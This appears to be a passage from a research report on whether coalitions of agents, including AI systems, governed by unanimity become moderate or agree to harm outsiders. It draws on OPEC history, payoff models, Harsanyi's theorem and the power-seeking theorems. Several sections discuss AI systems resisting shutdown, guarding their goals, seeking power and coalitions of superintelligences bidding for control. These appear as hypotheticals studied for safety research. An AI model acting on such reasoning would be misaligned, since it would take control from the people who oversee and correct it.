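# When coalition members agree at outsiders' expense: shared instrumental goals and the limits of unanimity

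## The moderation argument and the objection to it

When every member of a group can veto its decisions, people often expect the group to act moderately, because anything extreme will offend somebody in it. The objection is that vetoes restrain a group only where its members disagree. Members who want different things may still all want the group to have more money or power, and they may all be content for outsiders to be worse off as a result.

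OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, is a familiar case. Its statute (2012) requires all full members to agree to every decision of its governing Conference, except on procedural matters. In December 1980 ministers from its 13 member countries met on Bali while two of those countries, Iran and Iraq, were at war. Time reported in *The cartel squabbles and then hikes the cost of crude* that Iraq was holding Iran's oil minister prisoner, the Iranians propped his photograph in their chief delegate's chair, and some Iraqi aides wore guns in the meeting room. After two days all 13 countries agreed to raise prices by $2 to $4 a barrel. The increase added an estimated $26 billion to the world's oil bill for 1981, which fell on buyers who had no vote in the decision.

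Four years earlier, on the same island, the need for unanimity had worked in the buyers' favour. Ministers could not agree whether to end a nine-month price freeze, according to Time's *OIL*, and since a price decision needed every member's support, the price stayed the same. The members were also less united in 1980 than their vote suggests. Letting everyone charge more is probably about the easiest thing for a group of sellers to agree on, and the new ceiling, $9 above the Saudi benchmark price, left each country a good deal of room to set its own price.

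### Terms

A *coalition*, such as OPEC or a multiparty government, is a set of agents (people, firms, states or AI systems) that decide and act together while keeping their own goals. A *member* is an agent whose consent the coalition's decisions require, as Iran and Iraq were at Bali. An *outsider* is anyone whom the decisions affect but whose consent they do not require, such as a motorist in Japan. Article 2 of OPEC's statute provides for due regard to an "efficient, economic and regular supply of petroleum to consuming nations", but those nations cannot vote on what that means.

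Under a *unanimity rule* a proposal passes only if no member vetoes it, and otherwise the status quo stands. Let s be the status quo, x a proposal, and uᵢ(x) a measure of how well x serves member i. If members vote by their own goals, x passes when uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every member i. If the inequality is also strict for at least one of them, x is a *Pareto improvement for the members*, meaning that it makes at least one member better off and no member worse off. The price rise at Bali was one, at least as the ministers saw it. Economists usually apply the term to everybody affected, but here the inequality covers only the members and so leaves out any loss to outsiders.

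An *external cost* is a loss that a decision causes to someone who had no say in it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate jobs and so shrink the demand on which they all depend. In this model, the size of the external cost can depend on how many firms decide together. When M of N firms choose their level of automation together to maximize their combined profit, they count the M/N of the lost demand that falls on them and ignore the 1 − M/N that falls on firms outside the pact. Four firms out of ten would therefore ignore 60% of the lost demand they cause.

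An agent wants a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to achieve its final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a stock example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI system whose final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. Such a system would by default try to stop anyone from tampering with that goal, since a successor that wanted fewer paperclips would probably make fewer. Agents with all sorts of final goals might also want money, information and power as means, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

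A *shared instrumental goal* is narrower, because all the members must want *the coalition* to achieve it, though their final goals differ. The Los Angeles Times reported in *OPEC Ministers Meet Privately to Put Lid on Production* that later in their war, Iran and Iraq both relied almost totally on oil revenue to pay for fighting each other. A higher oil price helped both war efforts, while a larger Iraqi production quota helped only Iraq's. The newspaper described the two countries' quota demands as a continual threat to OPEC's unity. Such disputes still delay the exporters' decisions. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, reported that Iraq had held up a review of members' production capacity, which OPEC and its allies had meant to use in setting output targets for 2027.

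### The case for moderation

Much of the worry about advanced AI is about agents with a single goal. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and nothing else, has no reason to spare anything it could turn into paperclips. According to the moderation argument, a coalition whose members have different goals and each hold a veto will not pursue any goal to such extremes, and is therefore less dangerous.

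The strongest form of the moderation argument holds that members' vetoes keep a coalition from adopting extreme plans. If one member wants to devote a resource entirely to its own end, another member who has a use for that resource vetoes the plan. The same happens to every other member's favourite extreme, so only plans that every member can accept survive. If the members find no such plan, they do nothing, which often suits outsiders well enough. The argument requires members only to look after themselves, not to be kind. Since a bid for control by one member threatens the rest, they have reason to watch for it. James Madison's case for a large republic with many factions is a related argument.

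Outsiders gain as a side effect, because a varied membership is likely to include someone who wants the same things they do, such as a clean river or a quiet border. This protection could be strong. If each of 20 members had a 10% chance of vetoing some harm, independently of the others, the chance that nobody would veto it would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

The moderation argument assumes that the members are independent, but coalitions rarely draw their members at random. OPEC's statute opens full membership to countries with substantial net exports of crude oil and "fundamentally similar interests" to those of the existing members. Its members differ in religion, alliances and form of government, and two of them have fought a war against each other, but none of them buys most of its oil.

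Two essays on the theory of agency give the moderation argument its most careful foundations, though neither author set out to defend it. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) starts with someone who prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. This person refuses to swap pepperoni alone for mushroom alone, or the reverse, whereas an indifferent person would accept either swap if it were free. Such preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that they leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. An ordinary utility function cannot describe them, because it gives each option one number and always favours the higher.

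A committee can. One member wants pepperoni and does not care about mushrooms, the other wants mushrooms and does not care about pepperoni, and any change needs the agreement of both. Give each pizza two scores, the pepperoni lover's first:

- plain cheese (0, 0)
- pepperoni (1, 0)
- mushroom (0, 1)
- both toppings (1, 1)

The committee accepts a change only if neither score falls. A switch from plain to pepperoni passes. A switch from pepperoni to mushroom fails because it lowers the first score, and switching back fails because it lowers the second.

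Wentworth generalizes from this that if a system's preferences never run in a circle, some committee whose members hold vetoes has the same preferences. A finite committee is enough when there are finitely many options. The essay's main example is financial markets. Traders accept deals that leave none of them worse off, and they never spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves, so what the market "prefers" depends on which traders gained wealth earlier.

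This result concerns how to describe a system. Wentworth does not claim that such committees are safe or even moderate, and has since argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that vetoing members have an incentive to sign contracts that merge them into one maximizer. The essay also has no outsiders in it, but suppose a neighbour has to pay for the pizza. Both members score higher with both toppings than with plain cheese, so the committee would accept that change whatever it cost the neighbour, even though it refuses to switch between pepperoni and mushroom.

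Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* (2024) is about the goals inside a single agent. Ngo had argued earlier that the goals of increasingly intelligent AIs would become more and more systematic until the AIs turned into "squiggle-maximizers", single-minded pursuers of something that looks arbitrary to humans. The later essay explores a reason why this might not happen, which is that existing goals may defend themselves. Ngo makes three assumptions:

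- One can treat an agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests with some awareness of their situation.
- The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal has to bargain with the others.
- Outside incentives shift the bargaining positions without dominating the agent's behaviour.

On these assumptions, even a crude early goal can keep its influence, because it gained it before the other goals had clever subagents supporting them. Ngo compares this to the way childhood goals still influence an adult. The essay concludes that AIs "may resist" moving towards squiggle-maximization if their ordinary goals have enough bargaining power.

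Ngo claims little more than that. He describes the picture as speculative and vague, and leaves open what would hold a later, smarter version of an agent to the bargains of an earlier one. He hopes that AIs will treat humans somewhat as people treat their own younger selves, whose wishes are easy to honour, but warns against wishful thinking about this. Even if the theory succeeded, it would explain only why a goal already represented in the coalition stays represented. Ngo does suggest that a subagent aligned with humans might gain influence because it could warn humans about the other subagents. Humans would then be represented in the coalition, but their safety would depend more on that subagent than on the variety of the other members.

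A commenter on the essay makes a much bolder case, arguing that evolution favours coalition builders because well-coordinated defensive coalitions detect power-seekers early and destroy them. The commenter cites the Persian and Roman empires, which were lenient towards local religions and customs, but also raises two good objections to the argument. The commenter concedes that a coalition of superintelligences might respect human values no more than humans respect the values of ants, and adds in a footnote that the empires' leniency applied "if you surrendered!"

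There is no general theorem that coalitions are safe, and the mathematics for one may not exist yet. *Hierarchical Agency*, an essay on agents made of other agents, calls a good formalism for such systems a critical missing piece in AI alignment. Economists have more developed models of bargaining, but these do not necessarily account for outsiders. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) analyses when negotiating parties all join one binding agreement, an outcome that is efficient for them. In discussing AI agents, it notes that this agreement could be a cartel from everyone else's point of view, and that the model does not distinguish a cartel from an agreement that is harmless to outsiders.

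### The objection

The objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A veto blocks a proposal only if some member would rather keep the status quo.
2. Members with different final goals can want the coalition to obtain the same means.
3. Outsiders have no veto.
4. Therefore a unanimity rule can permit a coalition to harm outsiders, even when its members' final goals differ.

Most of this reasoning follows from definitions. Vetoes bind only where members disagree, provided that members vote by their own goals, and outsiders have no veto, although it takes facts to identify the outsiders of a particular coalition. The claim that different final goals can call for the same means is factual, but one true example is enough to establish it, and Bali is one. The conclusion is therefore secure but rather weak, and few defenders of vetoes would deny it.

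The dispute is about how often coalition members agree at outsiders' expense and how much harm this does, and the objection needs evidence on both points. For the objection to hold, shared instrumental goals have to be common, and pursuing them has to harm outsiders. No member can care enough about the outsiders to veto on their behalf, since a single veto is enough under a unanimity rule. The members also have to keep their bargain after the vote. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, for instance, a firm gains by breaking a pact whether or not the others honour it, which benefits customers if the pact is a cartel.

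*The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* gives a reason to expect shared instrumental goals to be common. As a group grows larger and more diverse, fewer sub-goals are useful to everyone in it. Any that remain must be useful for many different purposes, which is what makes them instrumentally convergent. If this is right, adding members with new goals removes harmless special projects from the agenda first and the pursuit of resources and influence last, which is roughly the opposite of what the moderation argument predicts.

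The essay's author is cautious about the idea and thinks one version of it is trivial and another empirically false. The argument also assumes that the members' goals do not conflict. A commenter adds that members who saw the drift coming and disliked it could work together to stop it. The author suspects that groups will prefer resources that members can share without giving anything up, such as administrator access to a computer system, to those they have to split, such as money. OPEC's history fits that guess fairly well, since all exporters can benefit from a higher price at once, while a larger quota for one country means a smaller one for another.

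*Summary of the sequence* reports contrary evidence from simulations with reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error from rewards). Agents with unrelated final goals tended to have conflicting instrumental goals as well, and they competed unless the experimenters actively tried to align their final goals. This is a serious problem for the inference from "every member wants power" to "the members will seek power together", since two agents that want the same territory have a reason to fight. Before they can agree, they need something that the coalition can get for both of them at once, and the easiest source may be an outsider who has it and cannot vote.

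Each kind of evidence addresses only part of the dispute. Formal models can establish what a unanimity rule permits, but not how often coalition members act on it. Laboratory researchers can isolate the rule's effect by varying who holds a veto and who pays, but they usually study strangers playing for small sums. The histories of cartels, colonial ventures and multiparty governments involve large stakes and real victims, but the effect of the voting rule is hard to separate from other influences, and historians know more about the coalitions that held together than about those that never formed. Experiments with AI agents bear most directly on AI coalitions, but they test particular models in simplified settings, and the models change within months.

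## What a unanimity rule blocks and what it lets through

A proposal must satisfy uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every member, but not for outsiders. A small example with invented numbers shows which proposals this condition blocks.

### Three proposals

Ana, Ben and Cleo form a coalition, and everyone else affected by its decisions is in one group, the outsiders. The table gives each party's gain or loss in money, compared with the status quo.

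| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Outsiders | Members' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: spend the common pool on Ana's goal | +10 | −4 | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| P2: raise revenue from outsiders | +10 | +10 | +10 | −50 | +30 |
| P3: spare outsiders at a small cost | −1 | −1 | −1 | +20 | −3 |

Ben and Cleo veto P1. A *weighted-sum maximizer* is an agent that multiplies each member's utility by a fixed weight and always picks the option with the highest total. It would accept P1 if the weights were equal, because Ana gains slightly more than Ben and Cleo lose combined. The moderation argument holds in this case, because the vetoes keep Ana from spending everyone's money on her own goal.

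The rules agree on the other two proposals. They accept P2, which gains the members 30 but loses the outsiders 50, and reject P3, which would save the outsiders 20 for a total loss of 3.

Even the veto on P1 depends on a ban on *side payments*, which are transfers some members make to another in return for consent. If side payments are allowed, Ana can give Ben and Cleo 4.5 each and still come out 1 ahead, so P1 passes. When members can pay one another freely and manage to agree on a split, a unanimity rule lets through anything that raises their combined total, just as an equal-weight sum does. The veto still helps Ben and Cleo, since Ana has to compensate them, but it makes no difference to the outsiders.

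The example assumes that all three members gain from P2. Whether members with different final goals want their coalition to gain money or power depends on their circumstances, not on the voting rule.

### More members, more vetoes

Suppose member i's gain from a proposal is r + εᵢ, where r is the same for every member and εᵢ is drawn independently for each member from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A member approves if the gain is at least zero, which happens with probability Φ(r), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. All n members approve with probability Φ(r)ⁿ. Like the three proposals, this model is an illustration and is not based on data.

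Proposals with r = 0 are worth nothing to a member on average, though they may benefit one or two members greatly. Proposals with r = 2 benefit nearly every member. The last two columns of the table assume a hundred proposals, half of each kind.

| Members | Chance of passing, r = 0 | Chance of passing, r = 2 | Passed out of 100 | Share of those passed with r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% | 74 | 66% |
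| 3 | 13% | 93% | 53 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 79% | 40 | 99.9% |

Adding vetoes filters out the special projects and leaves the shared gains. Fewer proposals pass, but those that do increasingly offer every member something. The model doesn't specify where the shared gains come from. Outsiders lose nothing if the gains come from better irrigation, but if they come mostly from taking what outsiders have, nearly everything the ten-member coalition decides is at outsiders' expense.

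The moderation argument has a fair answer to this criticism. The single decision-maker passes about 49 of the 50 shared-gain proposals, and the coalition of ten passes about 40. As long as the same proposals come up, an extra veto can prevent harms but cannot add any. The coalition's record looks worse because vetoes have blocked its harmless projects, so outsiders would be wrong to judge it by that record.

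This answer is weak where it assumes that the same proposals come up, because people who draft proposals learn what passes. If everyone in the ten-member coalition dropped their pet projects and brought only shared-gain proposals, all 100 proposals would have r = 2 and about 79 would pass, well above the single decision-maker's 49. How far drafters would shift their effort is an empirical question, and it probably varies a lot with how much work a proposal takes.

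The assumption that the personal parts are independent matters even more. It justifies multiplying the members' approval probabilities together, which gives the 0.1%. If each pair of personal parts had a correlation of one half, ten members would all approve an r = 0 proposal with probability 1/11, or about 9%. If the personal parts were perfectly correlated, all ten members would vote the same way and approve half of such proposals. Conflict between members makes unanimous approval less likely. When they are dividing a fixed sum, any change that gives one member more must give another less, so no change can pass.

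### A single objector

Now suppose Cleo cares about the outsiders, so that each unit they lose counts as a loss of w to her. P2 is then worth 10 − 50w to her, and she vetoes it if w is above 0.2. That threshold is not very high, since someone who would give up 25 cents to spare a stranger the loss of a dollar exceeds it.

Side payments make it harder for a member's concern for outsiders to block a plan. Ana and Ben gain 20 between them from P2, and if they give all of it to Cleo, her total comes to 30 − 50w, so she refuses only if w is above 0.6. Suppose w is 0.4. Without payments, P2 leaves Cleo 10 worse off once she counts the outsiders' loss, so Ana and Ben can each pay her slightly more than 5 and keep the rest. All three then accept P2, and the outsiders still lose 50. In general, when side payments are possible, an objector must weight outsiders by more than the members' total gain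 divided by the outsiders' loss. If the members gain nearly as much as the outsiders lose, the plan will therefore go through unless some member cares about strangers nearly as much as about herself, or thinks the harm is wrong no matter what she is paid.

A veto also helps a member block proposals much more than it helps her pass them. Cleo would welcome P3 if w were above 0.05, but Ana and Ben would veto it. She would have to pay each of them 1 to accept it, which is worth it to her only if w is above 0.15.

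Still, a larger coalition is more likely to contain an objector. If each of ten members independently had a 10% chance of being an objector the others could not buy off, the chance of having at least one would be 65%. Laboratory experiments in which participants can gain at a third party's expense can give some idea of how common such people are.

This result again depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If an objector vetoes P2, each of the other members loses 10, so they have good reason to find out what a candidate thinks before admitting her, and a candidate who dislikes living off outsiders may never apply. Suppose that one applicant in ten is an objector and that the existing members spot and reject nine in ten objectors. About 1% of those they admit will then be objectors, and the chance that ten members include at least one falls from 65% to roughly 10%.

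Something similar can happen without screening if members come from the same circles. If half of all coalitions recruit from a population where 20% of people are objectors, and the other half from a population with none, an average member still has a 10% chance of being an objector, but only 45% of coalitions contain one. Outsiders most need to worry about the coalitions without one. OPEC's statute includes this kind of selection in its membership rule, whether or not its drafters intended it.

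### Groups that have a utility function

So far, this report has treated the coalition as a set of members who can each veto a proposal. Economists more often ask what preferences a group itself would have, if it had any, and the classic answer is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955.

The setting involves risk, so the options are lotteries over outcomes. Assume that every member ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the group does too. Assume also that the group respects the Pareto principle, so that whenever every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group agrees. Then, as Danan summarizes the result in *Partial Utilitarianism* (2022), the group can only be ranking options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In the notation of Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, the group's utility function is

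u₀ = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ + β,

where no weight αᵢ is negative and at least one is positive.

The idea behind the theorem is fairly simple. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the Pareto principle applies in both directions, so the group must be indifferent too. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the members' utilities. This dependence must be linear because expected utility is linear in probabilities for both the members and the group. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), however, Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which prompted a series of new proofs.

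The first step excludes the outsiders. If two outcomes are identical for every member, the group has to treat them as equally good, even if outsiders lose 50 in one and nothing in the other. Harsanyi was thinking of a whole society, in which everyone counts as a member. When a coalition satisfies the theorem's assumptions for its members alone, outsiders affect its choices only to the extent that some member cares about them.

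Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have weights a, b and c, and none of them cares about outsiders. P2 scores 10(a + b + c), which is positive whatever the weights are, and P3 scores −(a + b + c), which is always negative. Bargaining over the weights therefore affects only P1, which passes if 10a is larger than 4(b + c). Members might argue for years about their relative influence without changing anything for outsiders.

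Veto rules can also be described using weighted sums of the members' interests. A proposal leaves no member worse off exactly when it does at least as well as the status quo under every possible set of non-negative weights. Danan's framework allows a group to use several weighted sums and act only when all of them favor a proposal, and the Pareto ranking is the extreme case that uses every possible sum. A unanimity rule is thus the most cautious way of adding up the members' interests, but none of the sums includes the interests of outsiders.

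The theorem assumes that everybody uses the same probabilities, which limits how well it applies to real coalitions. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that it fails when members have their own subjective probabilities. Small departures from the Pareto principle do less damage. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a decision-maker who nearly respects the principle still behaves approximately like a weighted sum.

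Members may also be unsure what they want. Kurata and Nakamura represent such a member by a set of utility functions. The member calls one option at least as good as another only if all of these functions agree, and otherwise reserves judgment. They add to the usual Pareto principle the requirement that if no member finds x at least as good as y, the group must not either. The group therefore has to keep any utility function that all its members consider plausible. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all took seriously the same standard by which P2 is a disgrace, the group could not approve P2 without reservation. A doubt that only Cleo has is protected much less, because the group may include it in one of its weighted sums and then give her a weight of zero.

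### Contracts between members

Harsanyi's theorem describes groups that already rank all their options. A coalition whose members hold vetoes leaves some options unranked, but Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that its members would gain by signing contracts that fill in the missing rankings.

In their example, John and David are choosing a pizza together. Occasionally someone offers them a different one, and they swap only if both prefer it.

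| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni, although both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract giving up these vetoes. Together they now have a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

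To see why both would sign, suppose that on half of all evenings they have a mushroom pizza and are offered one swap, for anchovy. On the other half they have anchovy and are offered one swap, for pepperoni. With vetoes they keep what they have, which gives David an average of 2 and John 1.5. With the contract they always swap, so David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

The contract can backfire if the offers are lopsided. Suppose the pepperoni offer comes on three evenings out of four. David then averages 2.5 with vetoes but 2.25 under the contract, because he gives up anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, the pair get anchovy as often as they did with vetoes, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

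Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any system that prefers B to A but cannot rank some third option C against either. Such a system can always fill in its missing preferences at random in a way that shifts probability from A to B and leaves C as likely as before. Renegotiating stops being worthwhile only when no such trio of options remains, at which point a utility function describes the system's preferences. They present this as an intuitive argument and list several gaps in it. The argument assumes that members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign a contract. Members who disagree about which offers are coming may not find a contract they all want, although they could perhaps bet on their disagreement. Bargaining over the terms may also break down.

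The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the conclusion. His *There are no coherence theorems*, published a few months earlier, argued that no theorem shows that agents must either maximize expected utility or follow plans that are worse by their own standards. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that do not resist being switched off.

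Thornley replied that the losses in the pizza example come from short-sightedness. Suppose John and David can get from mushroom to pepperoni only by way of anchovy. If they look only one step ahead, John vetoes the first swap and they are stuck. If they compare whole plans, they make both swaps, because both of them end up better off. They need no contract to do this, and they still have no ranking between mushroom and anchovy when those are the only options. A committee that cannot see ahead does not notice what it is missing, so it has no reason to write a contract either. Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades will come up. Thornley answered that they can assign probabilities to future offers and compare plans on that basis.

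*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supplies proofs for Thornley's side. Its rule is to choose any currently acceptable plan that was not strictly worse than another of those plans at an earlier stage. An agent with incomplete preferences who follows this rule and plans by reasoning backwards never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Its preferences also need not become complete over time. When options turn up that the agent had never thought of, there is a permanent limit on how much more complete its preferences become. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a defence of expected utility theory, finds problems with solutions that rely on sticking to a plan when they are spelled out in detail. But Thornley notes that an agent with incomplete preferences uses its plan only to break ties and never has to act against a definite preference.

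Thornley seems to have the stronger argument on the narrow question, at least for members who can plan together and keep to the plan. We don't need to settle that question here, because the outsiders do equally badly on both accounts.

Suppose that Ben and Cleo have pet projects like Ana's, each worth +10 to its owner and −4 to each of the other two members. Separately, all three projects fail. As a package, they give each member 10 − 4 − 4 = 2. Members who sign contracts would agree to stop vetoing one another's projects. Members who follow Thornley's advice would compare doing all three projects with doing none, and would choose to do all three. If each project also left the outsiders 5 worse off, the members' vetoes had incidentally spared the outsiders those losses, and no longer do. P2 passes and P3 fails whether members use simple vetoes, contracts or careful planning.

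An objector still has some influence after a merger, but less than she has with a veto. Cleo's veto stops P2 if w is above 0.2. A merged maximizer with equal weights gives P2 a score of 30 − 50w, so it rejects P2 only if w is above 0.6, the same threshold as with side payments. If Cleo foresaw P2, she would ask for something before she signed.

### When everyone affected has a vote

A well-known economic argument for unanimity is that it protects people from harm. In 1896, the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament vote on each item of public spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass it only with nearly unanimous support. Taxpayers would then seldom have to pay for something worth less to them than it cost them.

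James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built on this idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined someone choosing a voting rule for a group of N people without knowing which side of its future decisions they will be on. In their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, this person weighs two costs, each of which depends on Nₐ, the number of people who have to agree before the group acts:

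- Cᵢ, the expected cost to person i of what others do, which falls as Nₐ rises
- Dᵢ, the expected cost to person i of the time and bargaining that go into decisions, which rises with Nₐ

If any one resident could order street repairs at the town's expense, everybody would order too many, because each pays only a small share of the bill. The more residents who have to agree, the fewer bad orders get through, until at unanimity Cᵢ reaches zero because nobody consents to being harmed.

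The opposing consideration is Dᵢ, the cost of bargaining. When a group needs everyone's consent, each person has a monopoly on something the others need and can hold out for most of the benefit. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in large groups this cost might approach infinity. A rational person therefore picks the K that minimizes Cᵢ + Dᵢ, which usually means less than full agreement. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, treats bargaining costs as the only rational economic reason to settle for less than unanimity.

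*The Rule of Unanimity* shows how the rule would deal with a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. The neighbours pay a tax, the factory's owners get a subsidy to install equipment that removes the smoke, and both sides vote in favour. If the neighbours would not pay enough to cover the owners' costs, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the damage was not a genuine external cost, leaving aside the cost of organizing the deal. This test disadvantages neighbours who value clean air but have no money to pay for it. The example also shows how much a unanimity rule favours whoever likes the status quo, since the neighbours have to pay to stop smoke they never agreed to.

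The neighbours at least have a vote. Cᵢ is the cost to a person "out of the total group N", so unanimity reduces it to zero only for people in that group. If the factory's owners were the whole electorate, they could agree unanimously to build a second chimney. *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015), an essay in the online forum Liberty Matters, distinguishes the idea that any set of people who agree on something may do it from the idea that the whole political community has to authorize every action. People tend to confuse the two. The essay concludes that Buchanan and Tullock start, at least implicitly, from the second. A cartel or an alliance has only the first kind of unanimity, so their argument cannot be used to justify what it does.

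If the outsiders vote alongside Ana, Ben and Cleo, P2 no longer passes, because the members would have to pay the outsiders 50 but would gain only 30. P3 passes, because the outsiders can pay each member 2 and still gain 14. With side payments, a proposal passes if and only if it raises the combined total for all four parties.

Outsiders without a vote can still pay the members to drop a plan. They would pay up to 50 to stop P2, and the members would accept anything over 30, but with a vote the outsiders could have blocked it for free. Being paid to drop one plan would also give the members a reason to come up with another.

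Under the all-affected principle, the moral version of this idea, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what gets decided, which depends partly on who votes. He proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in principle gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

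People affected by a decision can have a say without each having a veto, and giving them all a veto would hardly be possible. Rae (1975) argues that a universal right of consent is logically unattainable, because people cannot escape being vulnerable to the authority of others. In the factory example, either the neighbours live with smoke they object to or the owners live with a ban they object to, and no payment is certain to reconcile them. Buchanan and Tullock's bargaining costs are another obstacle, since a unanimity rule for everyone affected would give millions of people the power to hold out. Unanimity is workable mainly in small groups, and a group that makes far-reaching decisions can stay small only by leaving out most of the people it affects.

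## When members agree that the coalition should gain power

If all the members want the coalition to be richer or stronger, none of them will veto a plan to make it so. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied at length whether agents with different goals would all want power, but they have paid much less attention to whether such agents would want power for a group they belong to.

### Why many goals call for power

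Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that capable AI systems would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources, even if nobody built them to. One of his examples was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It would resist attempts to switch it off, since it can't play while it is off, and it would have a use for more computing power.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis. Some things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Money, for example, is useful for very different goals, and its owner can decide later what to spend it on. Security matters because an agent can't do much for any goal if it is destroyed or locked up. Freedom of action is useful to an agent that doesn't yet know which opportunities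 will come up.

### What the theorems establish

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first general proofs of something like this. It models the world as a finite set of states that an agent moves between. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. A state's power is roughly how well a perfect planner starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions.

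In their small example, an agent at a fork can shut down permanently, go left into a room with limited options, or go right into a room where it can settle in either of two states. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2, which is the average of one draw. The right-hand room has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the better of two draws.

The main proof works by swapping rewards. If a goal makes the left room the better choice, exchanging the rewards of matching states in the two rooms makes the right room better. So for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to states favour the room with more options as favour the other. Similar reasoning shows that most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown, at least for an agent that cares about its long-run average reward. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers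 Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the share in this example from at least half to at least three quarters.

The proofs cover perfect planners in finite worlds that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also show that the route to less power can be best for most goals. In one of their examples, a longer route leads to a position with power 3/4 and a shorter one to a position with power 2/3, but the shorter route is best for two thirds of randomly drawn goals.

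Philosophers have since asked how well this predicts what agents would do. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad says money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor.

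Thorstad's best argument against the theorem itself is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. Dreamland has more options than either room, so the same counting argument implies that the agent should prefer to go there under most goals. If that is absurd, because a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being off, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. If it isn't absurd, designers have an easy way to keep an AI harmless.

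Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. He then imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires. Given any two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or several stages, he finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but none towards resources or power as such. The bias towards having more choices later can even lead an agent to risk its life. If surviving a round of Russian roulette always brings another choice, while the safe option ends the game, most of these random agents will play the first round.

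Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic. His *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that if one position offers everything another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and then which position has more power may depend on the agent's goals. An agent that likes most outcomes wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that dislikes most outcomes wants the power to bring about the few good ones. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world of many competing agents, but more where an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power.

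This makes shared instrumental goals plausible for a coalition, but it is hardly enough to assume them. A member also compares a plan with its alternatives. Carlsmith lists what an AI system would have to weigh before making a bid for power: what success would bring, what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how content it is with its best alternative. His human example is an employee considering stealing $10 million from her company. She has about even odds of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live on the run. Under a unanimity rule, a plan has to pass this test for every member, so one member who is squeamish, cautious or content can stop it. This gives the moderation argument some real support.

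### From each member's power to the coalition's

All of these results are about a single agent's power. A member can want power for herself without wanting the coalition to have it, and none of these authors tries to show otherwise. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power means disempowering others, and Tarsney lists the same question as open. A member has an instrumental reason to strengthen the coalition only if she expects its strength to serve her own goals. That depends on whether members can use the new power jointly, whether they can divide it, and whether one can turn it on another.

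**Power that members can use jointly.** Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are all so meek that if any of them suggested a different topping, the rest would agree. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody's power reduces anyone else's. He adds that once people want different things and stop deferring, power becomes at least partly a matter of who can block whom.

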